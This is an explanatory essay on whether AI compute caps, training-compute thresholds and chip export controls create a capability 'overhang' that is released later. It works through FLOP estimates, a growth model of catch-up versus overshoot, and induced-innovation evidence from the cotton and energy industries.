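# Do compute limits store up later jumps in AI? Training caps, regulatory thresholds and chip export controls

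## The three kinds of compute limit and what an overhang is

Compute is the computing work that goes into an AI model, or the chips that do that work. Developers train a modern AI model by running a very large body of text or other data through it while software adjusts the billions of numbers that make it up, so that its predictions get better. For more than a decade, models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. Governments have taken an interest in compute because of this link and because it is easier to regulate than most other things in AI. Chips are physical goods, and a developer can work out the size of a training run before it begins, whereas nobody can be sure what a model can do until it exists.

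Governments can use three kinds of compute limit. A compute cap would forbid training runs, or holdings of chips, above a set size. A compute threshold attaches legal duties, such as reporting and safety testing, to runs above a set size without forbidding them. An export control requires sellers to get a licence before supplying certain chips, or access to them, to certain countries or firms. Critics argue that under such limits capability still builds up, in idle chips or better methods, and is released later in a sudden jump that leaves less time to adapt than steady progress would have. This stored-up capability is usually called an overhang, though people use the term for several different things.

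### Counting compute

Compute is an amount of work, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Filan (2024), in *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, explains a FLOP as a computer multiplying or adding two numbers. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-review article, likens the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled, so FLOP/s corresponds to the car's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of the A100, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. At that speed, one A100 running for a week (604,800 seconds) performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Multiplying this by the number of chips and the number of weeks gives the compute of the whole run.

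*Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that training GPT-2, a rudimentary text generator OpenAI released in 2019, took around 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or roughly ten A100s for a week. GPT-4, from 2023, took around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 10,000 times as much, which would keep 100,000 A100s busy for a week at full speed. According to Epoch AI, the largest training run of publicly known size is the one for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. It used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 25 times as much as GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million hours on the H100, a later Nvidia chip, and cost $490 million. A hundred thousand H100s would need a little over 100 days. The Grok 4 estimate relies on public statements from xAI that Epoch AI calls vague.

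There are only guesses about how much compute was used to train the frontier models of 2026. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an informal estimate and shows the calculation. About 200,000 H100s at 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each provide 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, and three months at 40% of that speed gives about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. On this basis, around 10²⁷ FLOP seems reasonable for Anthropic's model Mythos, but no developer has confirmed the figure.

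When a developer doesn't publish a model's compute, Epoch AI estimates it from the model's test scores. On models whose compute is known, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That error is small compared with a 10,000-fold rise, but it matters for a rule with a fixed threshold. In mid-2025 Epoch counted 33 models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP, and another 22 that it believed were below that threshold but could not rule out.

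People also disagree about which training compute to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the very large run in which a model acquires its general abilities, partly because later stages usually added only about 1% to the total. The European Union's AI Act counts those later stages too. Since Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024, developers have put far more compute into the later stages, so the 1% figure is out of date.

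Chips also need a common measure, because a chip's speed depends on the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers and about twice that on 8-bit numbers. United States export rules account for this with total processing performance (TPP), which is speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. The H100's TPP is about 15,800 at either length (roughly 1,000 × 16 or 2,000 × 8).

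Analysts add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing rate. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the world total at just over 15 million in January 2026. By November, Epoch AI (2026) put the largest single data centre at 1.5 million. H100-equivalents measure little besides arithmetic speed. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold.

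Then there is the quality of the methods. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a developer needs to reach a given capability, and it rises as researchers find better model designs and training procedures. Effective compute combines the two:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

If this year's methods need half the compute of last year's for the same result, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP today is equivalent to a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP last year. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that pace, the effective compute of the largest legal run could quadruple in a year and a half under a fixed FLOP cap. Heim and Koessler warn that there is no agreed way to measure effective compute, since the result depends on the performance test used, and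 they advise regulators against using it. A FLOP limit is therefore practical to enforce but only loosely limits capability.

### Caps, thresholds and export controls in law

The overhang objection applies most directly to caps, which seem to exist only as proposals. The EU's AI Act, President Biden's 2023 executive order and California's SB 1047 bill all use a training-compute threshold to determine which developers have legal duties, but none of them bans a training run because of its size. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in 2025, and California's governor vetoed the bill. As of November 2026, no country appears to have banned training above a given size, although a national measure that drew little attention abroad could have been missed.

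Thresholds, by contrast, are law in the EU, where developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the European Commission, evaluate the models and report serious incidents. Heim and Koessler say a threshold should serve as an "initial filter" that identifies models for closer scrutiny, which is then used to determine what precautions they need.

A cap and a threshold set at the same number can have very different effects. When the Biden order set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in October 2023, probably no existing model had crossed it. According to Epoch AI, the first model in its data to do so was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, and on current trends there would be around 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The threshold would have brought more and more firms under reporting duties, whereas a cap at the same level would have stopped nobody for sixteen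 months and then blocked all larger training runs. A threshold can hold back capability only to the extent that firms deliberately stay under it.

Export controls are also in force. The United States has required licences for sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These controls restrict where hardware can go, but they don't limit the size of a training run. A Chinese firm that cannot buy H100s may lawfully train as large a model as its chips allow. This matters for the overhang argument because developers under a cap may accumulate chips that they are not allowed to use together, whereas developers under export controls are short of chips. *Cruxes for overhang*, by the research group AI Impacts, makes a similar distinction, stating that overhang "clearly doesn't apply" to measures that raise the cost of compute. That is right about idle hardware, but developers short of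 chips could still learn to do more with less.

### What an overhang is

AI Impacts defines an overhang as how much leading laboratories could quickly increase their systems' capabilities if they wanted to and the rules allowed it. For a compute limit, the overhang is the capability developers could quickly add if someone lifted the limit or found a way around it.

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses "overhang" in an older sense. It describes a world that already has enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems by the time anyone writes the software, so that many copies of the first such system could be running almost at once. A commenter on *Cruxes for overhang* thinks this is what many people have in mind, and notes that GPT-4 probably took about 10,000 chips to train and about eight to run. A cap on training that did not limit the supply of chips would widen that gap. But the gap affects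 how many copies of a model could run, and the dispute over compute limits is mostly about how capable the best model would be.

An overhang, in the sense that matters for limits, is a potential for a jump, which may not happen. AI Impacts names two conditions that must both hold for it to happen. First, the limit has to end or fail suddenly, because if it is stable and nobody can evade it, what developers could do without it makes no difference. Second, progress has to be able to return to something like the path it would have followed without the limit. Otherwise developers resume at the old pace from where they stopped, and a two-year limit leaves them two years behind for good. AI Impacts expects the outcome to fall between a full return to that path and resuming at the old pace, but doesn't claim to know where.

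Critics often confuse catch-up, where AI returns to roughly the path it would have followed without a cap, with overshoot, where it goes beyond that path. Suppose a cap holds the largest training run at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for two years. Frontier training compute has been growing about fivefold a year, so without the cap the largest run would have reached 1.25 × 10²⁸ FLOP. (That trend may not last, since the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only about 2.5-fold a year.) If a developer trains a model with 10²⁸ FLOP soon after the cap ends, compute jumps 20-fold but is still slightly below the path without a cap, so this is catch-up. It becomes overshoot if researchers, with nothing larger to train during those two years, also made their methods four times as efficient as they would otherwise have become. The same run would then be equivalent to 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP with the methods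 that would have existed without the cap, or about three times the largest run that would have taken place.

Catch-up brings dangerous models no earlier than they would have come without the cap, but society loses the chance to watch and adjust to slightly weaker systems first. That loss may be serious (AI Impacts argues that time is worth most when models are close to dangerous), but it has to be weighed against whatever people did with the delay. Overshoot is much harder to defend because it brings dangerous models sooner than if nobody had acted. It also requires more than idle chips, because the world must end up with more chips, or better methods for using them, than it would have had without the cap.

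The jumps described so far come after a limit ends, among the developers it restrained. A regional jump can happen while the limit is still in force, when development speeds up in places the limit does not reach. This can happen because firms move there or rent chips there, or because local firms pick up business that the restrained ones have lost. AI Impacts observes that any rule short of a global one favours laboratories outside its territory, and that a very strict American rule could drive leading firms to try to leave, or make those that stayed irrelevant. A regional jump should be measured against the path the region would have followed without the limit. The region can run far ahead of that path while the world as a whole falls behind its own, since relocation takes time and newcomers may start with less. That might count as a partial success if the aim was to slow AI down everywhere,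 but not if it was to keep capability out of a rival's hands.

### The routes from a limit to a jump

Unused hardware is the most familiar route. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes the general pattern, in which a technology pauses while an important input to it keeps improving. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated how many runs of GPT-4's size the biggest data centre of December 2025 could complete in a month; a cap at that size would have kept its owner from putting all that capacity into one model. Claims about how fast such a reserve grows need care. A contributor to the forum discussion *Against argument from overhang risk* estimated that after a three-year pause a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much compute, which implies a fourfold improvement every year. Epoch AI estimates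 that chip performance has historically improved by about 40% a year, or less than threefold over three years, although that is speed per chip, not per dollar. Another route is redirected research, in which people barred from training larger models work on getting more out of each FLOP. AI Impacts doubts that this would amount to much, asking why laboratories would not already have been pursuing those gains. Developers may also keep their runs just under the limit and work on making them perform like larger ones, which a threshold could prompt as well as a cap.

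Other routes run between developers or countries. A laboratory short of chips may publish a way to train with less compute, and a laboratory with plenty of chips can apply it to a far larger run, so the restriction ends up speeding up developers it didn't target. A restricted developer can also regain its supply of chips through new licences, smuggling or domestic production, and then apply the efficient methods it has learned to much more compute. A firm can also move training out of the restriction's reach by building data centres abroad or renting foreign chips over the internet. This renting, known as remote access, is one reason why overseas data centres became the subject of a United States rule in November 2026.

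## What happens when a cap is imposed and then lifted

A jump after a cap requires both a sudden end to the cap and developers who can catch up. Zach Stein-Perlman set out these two conditions in *Cruxes for overhang*, a 2023 post for AI Impacts. Most of the post is about questions whose answers would settle the dispute, and he leaves nearly all of them open. There is now more evidence on several of them than when he wrote.

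### How a cap might end

A cap could expire on a fixed date or when a set condition is met. A government could repeal it because opinion about AI risk has changed or because a rival country has made an alarming advance. A court could strike it down, and developers could defeat it by training in secret or moving abroad. Stein-Perlman thinks a sudden end is plausible but far from inevitable. He adds that regulators can find runs above 10²⁶ FLOP much more easily than runs above 10²⁰, and that any fixed limit gets harder to police as the world's stock of chips grows.

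In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, AI Impacts gives reasons to expect caps to last. Legislatures tend to extend temporary rules, because the coalition that won the rule still exists at renewal, while the industry that opposed it has probably lost money and influence. Even when a ban ends, some restrictions usually remain. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences temporarily banned experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different sources). Strict guidelines replaced the ban a year later, and the rules are still tighter than before 1974.

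That pattern fits statutes better than executive action. President Biden's reporting threshold lasted less than fifteen months, and a cap based on an executive order could end just as quickly.

### Whether developers could catch up

Stein-Perlman suggests a thought experiment in which someone did a training run of GPT-4's size in 2018. If the resulting model would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, compute is most of what matters, and a developer released from a cap can return to its old path by buying more compute. If it would have been much worse, developers needed what they learned in the intervening years, partly from training intermediate models. He gives two reasons to doubt that developers would fully catch up.

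A cap can leave developers behind where they would otherwise have been, even after it is lifted, for two reasons. The first is that they have had less practice with large training runs. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better for a developer that had done one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. The second is that progress in AI leads to more progress, because better models bring in revenue, attract investors and researchers, produce useful data and help with the research itself. The revenue link has become easier to see since 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and such growth helps the company secure more chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, against $433 million in the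 whole of 2023. A cap in force since 2023 would have reduced that revenue, though nobody can say by how much, since methods would still have improved. Stein-Perlman also mentions a loop that slows progress, in which frightening capabilities turn the public or governments against AI. He judges that the loops speed up progress on balance, so a cap that interrupts them leaves developers further behind.

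AI Impacts searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where an outside cause paused a steady trend and rapid growth then brought progress back to the trend. The closest match was the land speed record, which barely moved between 1939, when war diverted industry, and 1963, when a jet-powered car first broke it. Two years of very fast progress followed, though the record didn't quite reach the old trend line. Progress in optical cables and particle accelerators also paused and then sped up, but for technical reasons internal to each technology.

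This is weak evidence, because only technologies interrupted from outside can show an overhang, and AI Impacts discusses few of those. The racing cars are still a useful comparison. They made up almost none of the market for jet engines, so the engines kept improving while the record did not change. AI is one of the largest markets for the chips it depends on, so a cap on AI could also slow improvements in chips.

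### A worked example

A simple model helps to separate the assumptions. Effective compute is training compute C times algorithmic efficiency A. Without a cap, the hardware available for the largest run grows by a factor h each year and efficiency grows by a factor a. After T years, effective compute has grown by

(h × a)ᵀ

A cap holds C fixed. Efficiency still improves, but by aˢ a year instead of a, where s stands for the effect of scarcity on research. If s is below 1, researchers find improvements more slowly, perhaps because they can't test ideas on larger runs. If s is above 1, scarcity makes them find improvements faster. If the hardware keeps growing in the meantime and developers can use all of it when the cap ends, the total growth since the cap began is

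(h × aˢ)ᵀ

This example assumes a two-year cap, with h = 5, the recent trend in frontier training compute, and a = 3, Epoch AI's median estimate of yearly algorithmic progress (range 2 to 6). Without the cap, effective compute would have grown 225-fold (25-fold from hardware times 9-fold from methods). With s = 0.7, methods improve 4.7-fold during the cap and hardware contributes a 25-fold jump when it ends, for a total of about 116-fold. With s = 1.2, methods improve 14-fold and the total is about 349-fold. s is uncertain because researchers disagree about how much algorithmic progress depends on compute.

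Dividing the second formula by the first cancels h. If developers catch up fully in hardware, a cap therefore leads to overshoot only when s is above 1, however many chips have accumulated. The accumulated chips do determine the size of the step when the cap ends. In this example, effective compute grows 15-fold a year without a cap, so a 25-fold step is equal to about 14 months of ordinary progress in one training run.

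With s = 0.7, the same conversion puts developers about three months behind the path without a cap, which looks like a small delay for a two-year restriction. With s = 1.2, they end up two months ahead, which is also a modest difference.

These totals do not show how the cap shifts time from stronger models to weaker ones. In the s = 0.7 case, effective compute stays between 1 and 4.7 times its starting level for 24 months instead of about 7. It then jumps to 116 times that level in one step, an increase that would otherwise have taken 14 months. Society therefore gains 17 months with weaker models and loses 14 months with stronger ones. Whether that is a good exchange depends on another of Stein-Perlman's cruxes, which is how much powerful models help safety research. The cap gives safety researchers a lot more time if they can do most of their work on weaker models, but it probably does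 harm if they need models close to the dangerous ones.

The effect of a cap also depends on when it ends. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof argues that preparation is most useful in a "critical window" just before capabilities become dangerous. A cap that ends shortly before that window makes developers rush through it. If the cap ends long before, the rebound is over by the time the window opens, and the effect is roughly neutral.

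A growing reserve also makes a cap harder to keep in place, as felipecalerof points out, because more developers can afford to reach the limit and each would gain more by breaking it. Grok 4's training run cost an estimated $490 million. If a cap had held the largest run at that size for two years, with s = 0.7 and compute per dollar improving 1.35-fold a year (Epoch AI's estimate), matching Grok 4 would then cost about $58 million, provided the better methods had spread. Many more firms and governments could pay that, so evasion becomes more likely the longer a cap lasts.

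### If the cap slows the building of chips

So far, hardware in the model has grown as if the cap didn't exist. *Against argument from overhang risk* objects to that assumption mainly because a pause on large training runs reduces demand for nearly everything that feeds into AI, including chip design, chip production, supporting infrastructure, research and new staff. To see the effect, we can let hardware grow only twofold a year during the cap (h = 2) and keep everything else the same.

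| Hardware growth during the cap | s | Gain from methods during the cap | Step when the cap ends | Total after two years | Position against the path without a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold a year | 0.7 | 4.7-fold | 25-fold | 116-fold | 3 months behind |
| 5-fold a year | 1.0 | 9-fold | 25-fold | 225-fold | level |
| 5-fold a year | 1.2 | 14-fold | 25-fold | 349-fold | 2 months ahead |
| 2-fold a year | 0.7 | 4.7-fold | 4-fold | 19-fold | 11 months behind |
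| 2-fold a year | 1.0 | 9-fold | 4-fold | 36-fold | 8 months behind |
| 2-fold a year | 1.2 | 14-fold | 4-fold | 56-fold | 6 months behind |

The step shrinks to fourfold, about six months of ordinary progress. Overshoot becomes very hard to reach because methods would have to improve 7.5-fold a year during the cap instead of threefold, which means s of about 1.8.

How much a real cap would slow chip building depends partly on how long people expect it to last. felipecalerof expects that a six-month pause would not affect hardware progress, but that a five-year limit would reduce demand for long enough to slow it, because chipmakers improve through large-scale production. The effect of a two-year cap would fall somewhere in between.

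The size of any jump after a cap is lifted also depends on what else developers can do with their chips. Recent evidence counts against a large effect, because a cap on single training runs restricts only a small part of that use. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs behind released models took 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. The estimates cover only three companies, have wide error bars, and measure money rather than FLOP, but they suggest that a developer under a cap would still have plenty of other uses for its chips.

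Customers would still pay for chips that a cap kept developers from pooling into one giant run, so firms would have a reason to keep building them. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. In 2026 the price of renting chips rose by about 30%, and demand for running models appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Developers could still move busy chips into a larger training run later, though they would have to take them away from customers. felipecalerof is therefore only partly right to expect a smaller overhang because the shortage would keep idle chips from piling up.

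The indirect effect, through revenue and investors' expectations, is the bigger unknown, but even a severe version would leave a reserve. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025 and that chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If buyers then held spending flat for two years, the stock would still roughly triple, ignoring worn-out chips, which corresponds to h of about 1.7. The h = 2 case therefore assumes that a cap almost stops growth in spending on AI chips, and a cap on single runs alone seems unlikely to slow spending that much.

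On the other hand, h = 5 is too high for chips alone. Epoch AI attributes the growth in training compute to faster chips (1.41-fold a year), more chips (1.69-fold) and longer training (1.53-fold). According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the computing power of leading systems has grown about 2.5-fold a year, or a little more than sixfold over two years. To reach 25-fold, a developer would have to get the remaining fourfold by training for longer, linking several sites or giving one run a larger share of its chips. This evidence seems to support a step of between fourfold and 25-fold, nearer fourfold if developers want the result quickly.

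### Partial catch-up and what the model leaves out

Developers may also fail to use all the hardware that exists. Suppose their hardware has grown fivefold a year, but at first they can use only enough of it to increase training compute fivefold instead of 25-fold. They are then ten months behind the path without a cap if s = 0.7, and five months behind if s = 1.2. If they could use none of the extra hardware, and training compute resumed its old growth from the capped level, they would be 17 months behind with s = 0.7. That is less than the full 24 months because methods improved in the meantime.

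A lack of money probably wouldn't hold developers back. Two years after Grok 4, a training run 25 times as large would cost about $6.7 billion if compute per dollar kept improving at its usual rate. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Developers would also have enough chips if data centre construction had continued. The largest data centre of November 2026, with the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s, could complete that run in just under six months.

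The developer would lack experience at that scale. Epoch AI expects investors to scale up in steps of about tenfold, checking the returns each time, and notes that a developer also learns from each step how well its methods work on larger runs. A cautious developer would probably do at least one intermediate run before the largest, with several months of training for each. On that schedule, the 25-fold increase would be spread over perhaps a year. *Against argument from overhang risk* argues that a rebound leaves safety researchers with less time only if it is much faster than the progress it replaces. Two years of hardware growth in one year would still be faster, though much less alarming than an overnight jump.

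If building had slowed during the cap, catching up would take longer. Epoch AI estimates that buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year. Building a large data centre takes one to two years, a very large one with its own power plant two to three, and a new chip factory four to five. Each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year. These are typical times, though xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days. Power may be the slowest part to recover because, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the power needs of leading systems have doubled every year. After two years, a system on the old trend would need four times the electricity, and if nobody had planned the supply during the cap, the chips couldn't run until it was available.

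A shortage of data could also limit the rebound, but a cap on training runs would do little to stop developers from preparing data. They already use research compute to generate synthetic data, and could stockpile it for a later run. However, they would have less data from people using more advanced models, because those models would not exist.

The model's most serious omission is that AI can speed up AI research, so A depends on how capable existing models are. Without a cap, better models would help researchers find better methods, leaving capped developers with more ground to make up. This is part of why Stein-Perlman doubts full catch-up. But a cap on training still lets developers run more copies of the models they already have. If those models can do useful research, a growing stock of chips means more automated researchers working on efficiency while the cap is in force. That would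 raise s, most of all for a cap that arrives late, after models have become good at research. felipecalerof proposes limiting a company's total research compute as well as its largest training run, which would limit experiments and automated researchers.

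## Why scarcity can redirect research: the theory of induced innovation

A cap can lead to overshoot only if scarcity makes researchers improve their methods faster than they otherwise would (s above 1). Economists have studied a similar question for almost a century. In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), John Hicks argued that when one input becomes more expensive relative to others, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Economists call this induced innovation, and their best-known examples are about labour. The historian H. J. Habakkuk thought that scarce labour pushed American manufacturers to mechanise faster than British ones in the nineteenth century. Robert Allen argues that high British wages explain why the spinning jenny spread quickly in Britain and slowly in France and India.

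One objection to the theory is that a firm gains from cutting any cost, whether or not the input is scarce. Suppose an AI developer spends $40 million a year on compute and $60 million on staff. Saving a tenth of the compute is worth $4 million and saving a tenth of the staff time is worth $6 million, so staff time is the better target however hard chips are to find. Now suppose the price of compute doubles. If the developer has to keep buying the same amount, its compute bill rises to $80 million and saving a tenth is worth $8 million. If staff or better data can do much the same job, it might buy only a quarter as much compute, so its bill falls to $20 million and saving a tenth is worth $2 million. A higher price therefore attracts more research into saving an input only if firms end up spending more on it, which depends on how easily they can replace it.

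### The price effect and the market-size effect

Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*, built a general theory around this point. Inventors in his model pay to design a machine or method that works with one particular input, and then profit from selling the design. A price effect draws them towards scarce inputs, because goods that need a scarce input sell for more. A market-size effect draws them towards abundant inputs, because an invention is worth more when there is more of the input to use it with. Hanlon (2014), in *Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, a study of the cotton industry, gives the value of a design in this model as

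V = β × p^(1/α) × Z / r

Z is the quantity of the input, p is the price of the good that firms make from it, r is the interest rate, and α and β are constants. When the input becomes scarce, Z falls, which makes the design less valuable, and p rises, which makes it more valuable.

Which effect wins depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is 0.5, a 10% rise in the relative price of compute makes firms cut their use of compute, relative to other inputs, by about 5%. If σ is 2, they cut it by about 20%. With compute and skilled labour as the two inputs, the model's long-run result is

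A / B = k × (C / L)^(σ − 1)

C is the quantity of compute and L the quantity of skilled labour. A is algorithmic efficiency, or how much the available methods get from each unit of compute, and B is how much they get from each hour of labour. The constant k reflects how costly each kind of invention is.

If compute becomes half as plentiful relative to labour, the effect on research depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two. When σ is 0.5, A/B, the ratio of compute-augmenting to labour-augmenting technology, rises by 41% as inventors shift towards saving compute, as Hicks expected. When σ is 1, the price and market-size effects cancel out and A/B stays the same. When σ is 2, A/B falls by half because firms move to other inputs and inventors follow them. Estimates of σ for AI research fall on both sides of 1.

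### Direction and total

The formula gives only the mix of research, so A/B can rise either because A improves faster or because work on B slows down. *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (Acemoglu, 2010) addresses the total amount of innovation and reaches a less encouraging answer than Hicks did. The paper is about scarce labour, but its mathematics applies to any input.

Acemoglu begins with an economy of competitive firms that choose their own technology and learn nothing from one another. These firms already use the methods that give the most output after costs, so if an input becomes slightly scarcer, they may switch methods but won't find a gain they had been missing. AI Impacts' doubt about redirected research rests on similar reasoning. Scarcity can produce real advances when firms have been investing too little in technology, either because others benefit from what they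 learn or because a supplier with market power sells the technology. The first case seems to fit AI fairly well, because methods leave a laboratory through publications and departing staff, which gives each laboratory too little reason to look for new ones.

Even then, scarcity can either encourage or discourage innovation. Under Acemoglu's condition, it encourages innovation if better technology lowers the marginal product of the scarce input, meaning the extra output from one more unit of it, and discourages innovation if better technology raises that marginal product. A machine that takes over a weaver's work makes an additional weaver less valuable, so a shortage of weavers is a reason to build more such machines. A model design that keeps improving as developers add compute makes additional compute more valuable, so a shortage of compute is a reason to invest less in that design, since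 there is less compute to use it with.

In the standard models of economic growth, better technology raises the marginal product of labour, so labour scarcity slows innovation. That is always true of the Cobb-Douglas function, a common formula for production in which σ equals 1. For methods that stretch the scarce input itself, as algorithmic efficiency does for compute, and when doubling all inputs doubles output, scarcity encourages innovation only if

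spending on the scarce input / spending on other inputs < (1 − σ) / σ

Compute has to be less than half of total costs if σ is 0.5, and less than three quarters if σ is 0.25. If σ is 1 or more, the condition can never hold. When compute makes up nearly all of the cost, using it more efficiently raises output almost in proportion, and each extra chip becomes worth more. This makes overshoot less likely at the largest laboratories, where compute probably takes up most of the budget, than at a smaller laboratory that spends mainly on people.

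Acemoglu also shows that, under fairly general conditions, forcing up a price has the same effect as reducing supply, so the result covers export controls that make chips more expensive as well as those that cut them off. In one of his numerical examples, a minimum wage raises pay from 4 to 5 and employment falls by almost half, but the technology index, which measures how far machines have replaced workers, rises only from 0.75 to 0.80. Output after costs can rise or fall, depending on how large a part the new machines play in production, so scarcity can speed up invention and still leave producers worse off.

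### What happened with cotton and energy

The American Civil War provides a clean historical test of the theory. In 1860 the United States supplied 77% of Britain's raw cotton and India 17%. The Union blockade of Southern ports from 1861 cut off most of the American supply, and British textile output fell by as much as half. Mills turned to Indian cotton, which existing machines handled badly because it was dirtier and had small seeds that clung to the fibre.

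Hanlon sorted British patents from 1855 to 1876 into 22 groups of technology for preparing and spinning cotton. Three groups dealt with the main problems of Indian cotton: gins, which remove seeds; openers and scutchers, which loosen and clean the fibre; and the parts of carding machines that take out dirt. Their share of the patents rose from 4–6% before the war to more than 15% during it, peaking in 1863. Patenting in these groups roughly tripled relative to the other 19. The result remains statistically significant under a very conservative test (p = 0.044), although the evidence on high-quality patents is weaker. The machinery changed too. Dobson & Barlow, a large manufacturer that had made no gins before the war, went through four gin designs in four years.

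Inventors worked on saving Indian cotton, the substitute, rather than the American cotton that had become scarce, so this doesn't support Hicks as it first appears to. Hanlon estimates that waste of Indian cotton fell from 22% to between 15.5% and 17.9%, while waste of other cotton, mostly American, went from 9.6% to about 10%. Indian cotton had become the bigger market, and the theory predicts that inventors will focus on it when σ is above 1. The price of Indian cotton fell relative to American cotton when the war began and then recovered, even though Indian cotton remained relatively plentiful. In Acemoglu's theory, this requires σ above 2.

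A laboratory that loses access to the best AI chips could respond in the same way, by writing software that gets more out of inferior chips. That would increase its usable compute without improving algorithmic efficiency.

In the cotton case, simple improvements appeared within a year, and more advanced machines followed. By 1867 the share of patents related to Indian cotton was back to 6%. Expectations probably contributed to the change in research direction, since by 1862 some observers thought that American cotton would stay scarce long after the war. A cap that everyone expects to last six months would give researchers much less reason to change direction.

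With energy, the effect on the scarce input is closer to what Hicks had in mind. In *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, Popp (1999) studied American patents from 1970 to 1994 in 22 energy technologies, half for supplying energy and half for using less of it. He measured each technology's share of all successful patent applications by Americans, so that a general rise or fall in patenting would not distort the result. Higher energy prices led to significantly more energy patenting, as did a more useful stock of earlier inventions, measured by how often later patents cited them. Patenting in most technologies peaked in the late 1970s, although energy prices kept rising until 1981. Popp attributes this to diminishing returns, as inventors used up the better ideas. If efficiency research in AI follows the same pattern, s would be highest early in a cap and fall as the cap went on.

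In Popp's (1998) simulation of a 10% energy tax, firms at first saved more energy by switching to other inputs than through induced innovation. In the long run, innovation saved much more because research accumulates.

None of this shows that scarcity increases innovation overall. In a 1999 study of household appliances, the economists Richard Newell, Adam Jaffe and Robert Stavins concluded that energy prices had changed the direction of innovation for many products but not its overall rate. Ley, Stucki and Woerter used patents and energy prices from industries in 18 mostly rich countries over 30 years. When energy prices had been 10% higher over the previous five years, industries produced 3.4% more green innovations, but the ratio of green to other innovations rose by 4.8%, which implies that other innovations fell by about 1%. This drop is small and could be statistical noise, but it suggests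 that some of the green research displaced other work.

How fast research can change direction also depends on how easily researchers can switch topics. In *Induced Innovation, Inventors, and the Energy Transition*, Dugoua and Gerarden (2023) found that very few inventors held patents in both clean and dirty energy. AI researchers can probably switch more easily, because making training runs larger and making them more efficient require many of the same skills.

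### Compute is also an input to the research

Inventors needed very little cotton to design a better carding machine, but AI researchers need a lot of compute to test a new training method, because they have to train models with it. Scarce compute therefore makes inventing more expensive, an effect that input scarcity doesn't have in the models Acemoglu and Hanlon use.

This splits s into two parts:

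s = d × q

Here d is the factor by which the share of research effort devoted to saving compute changes, and q is the factor by which that effort's productivity changes when there is less compute for experiments. If a laboratory raises that share from 50% to 70%, d is 1.4. If smaller experiments make the work 30% less productive, q is 0.7 and s is 0.98, so the much larger effort leaves speed almost unchanged. If the loss is only 10%, s is 1.26. A laboratory that already devotes 80% of its research effort to saving compute can't raise d above 1.25, however scarce compute becomes. Diminishing returns would make s lower in each case.

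A cap on single training runs is therefore more likely than an export control to push s above 1. The cap leaves most research compute alone, so q might stay close to 1, although researchers would lose the chance to test methods at larger scales. Under an export control, training runs and experiments compete for the same limited stock of chips, so q falls while d rises. Most public discussion of scarcity and efficiency has nevertheless been about export controls.

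An export control also divides laboratories into restricted and unrestricted ones, and the theory has different implications for each. These are the main cases:

| Conditions | Restricted laboratory | Unrestricted laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Little can replace compute (σ below 1), and efficiency research needs few chips | Shifts to efficiency and improves its methods faster than it would have without the restriction | Has less reason to work on efficiency, but can copy the restricted laboratory's methods |
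| Little can replace compute, and efficiency research needs many chips | Shifts to efficiency but improves its methods more slowly | Can run more experiments, so it may find more of the efficiency gains |
| Other inputs easily replace compute (σ above 1) | Works on substitutes, such as better data or software for weaker chips | Invests more in methods that exploit its plentiful compute |

The table assumes that the control gives the unrestricted laboratory more compute. That could happen if chips that would have gone to restricted buyers are sold to everyone else at a lower price. If chipmakers cut production instead, the unrestricted laboratory's incentives would hardly change.

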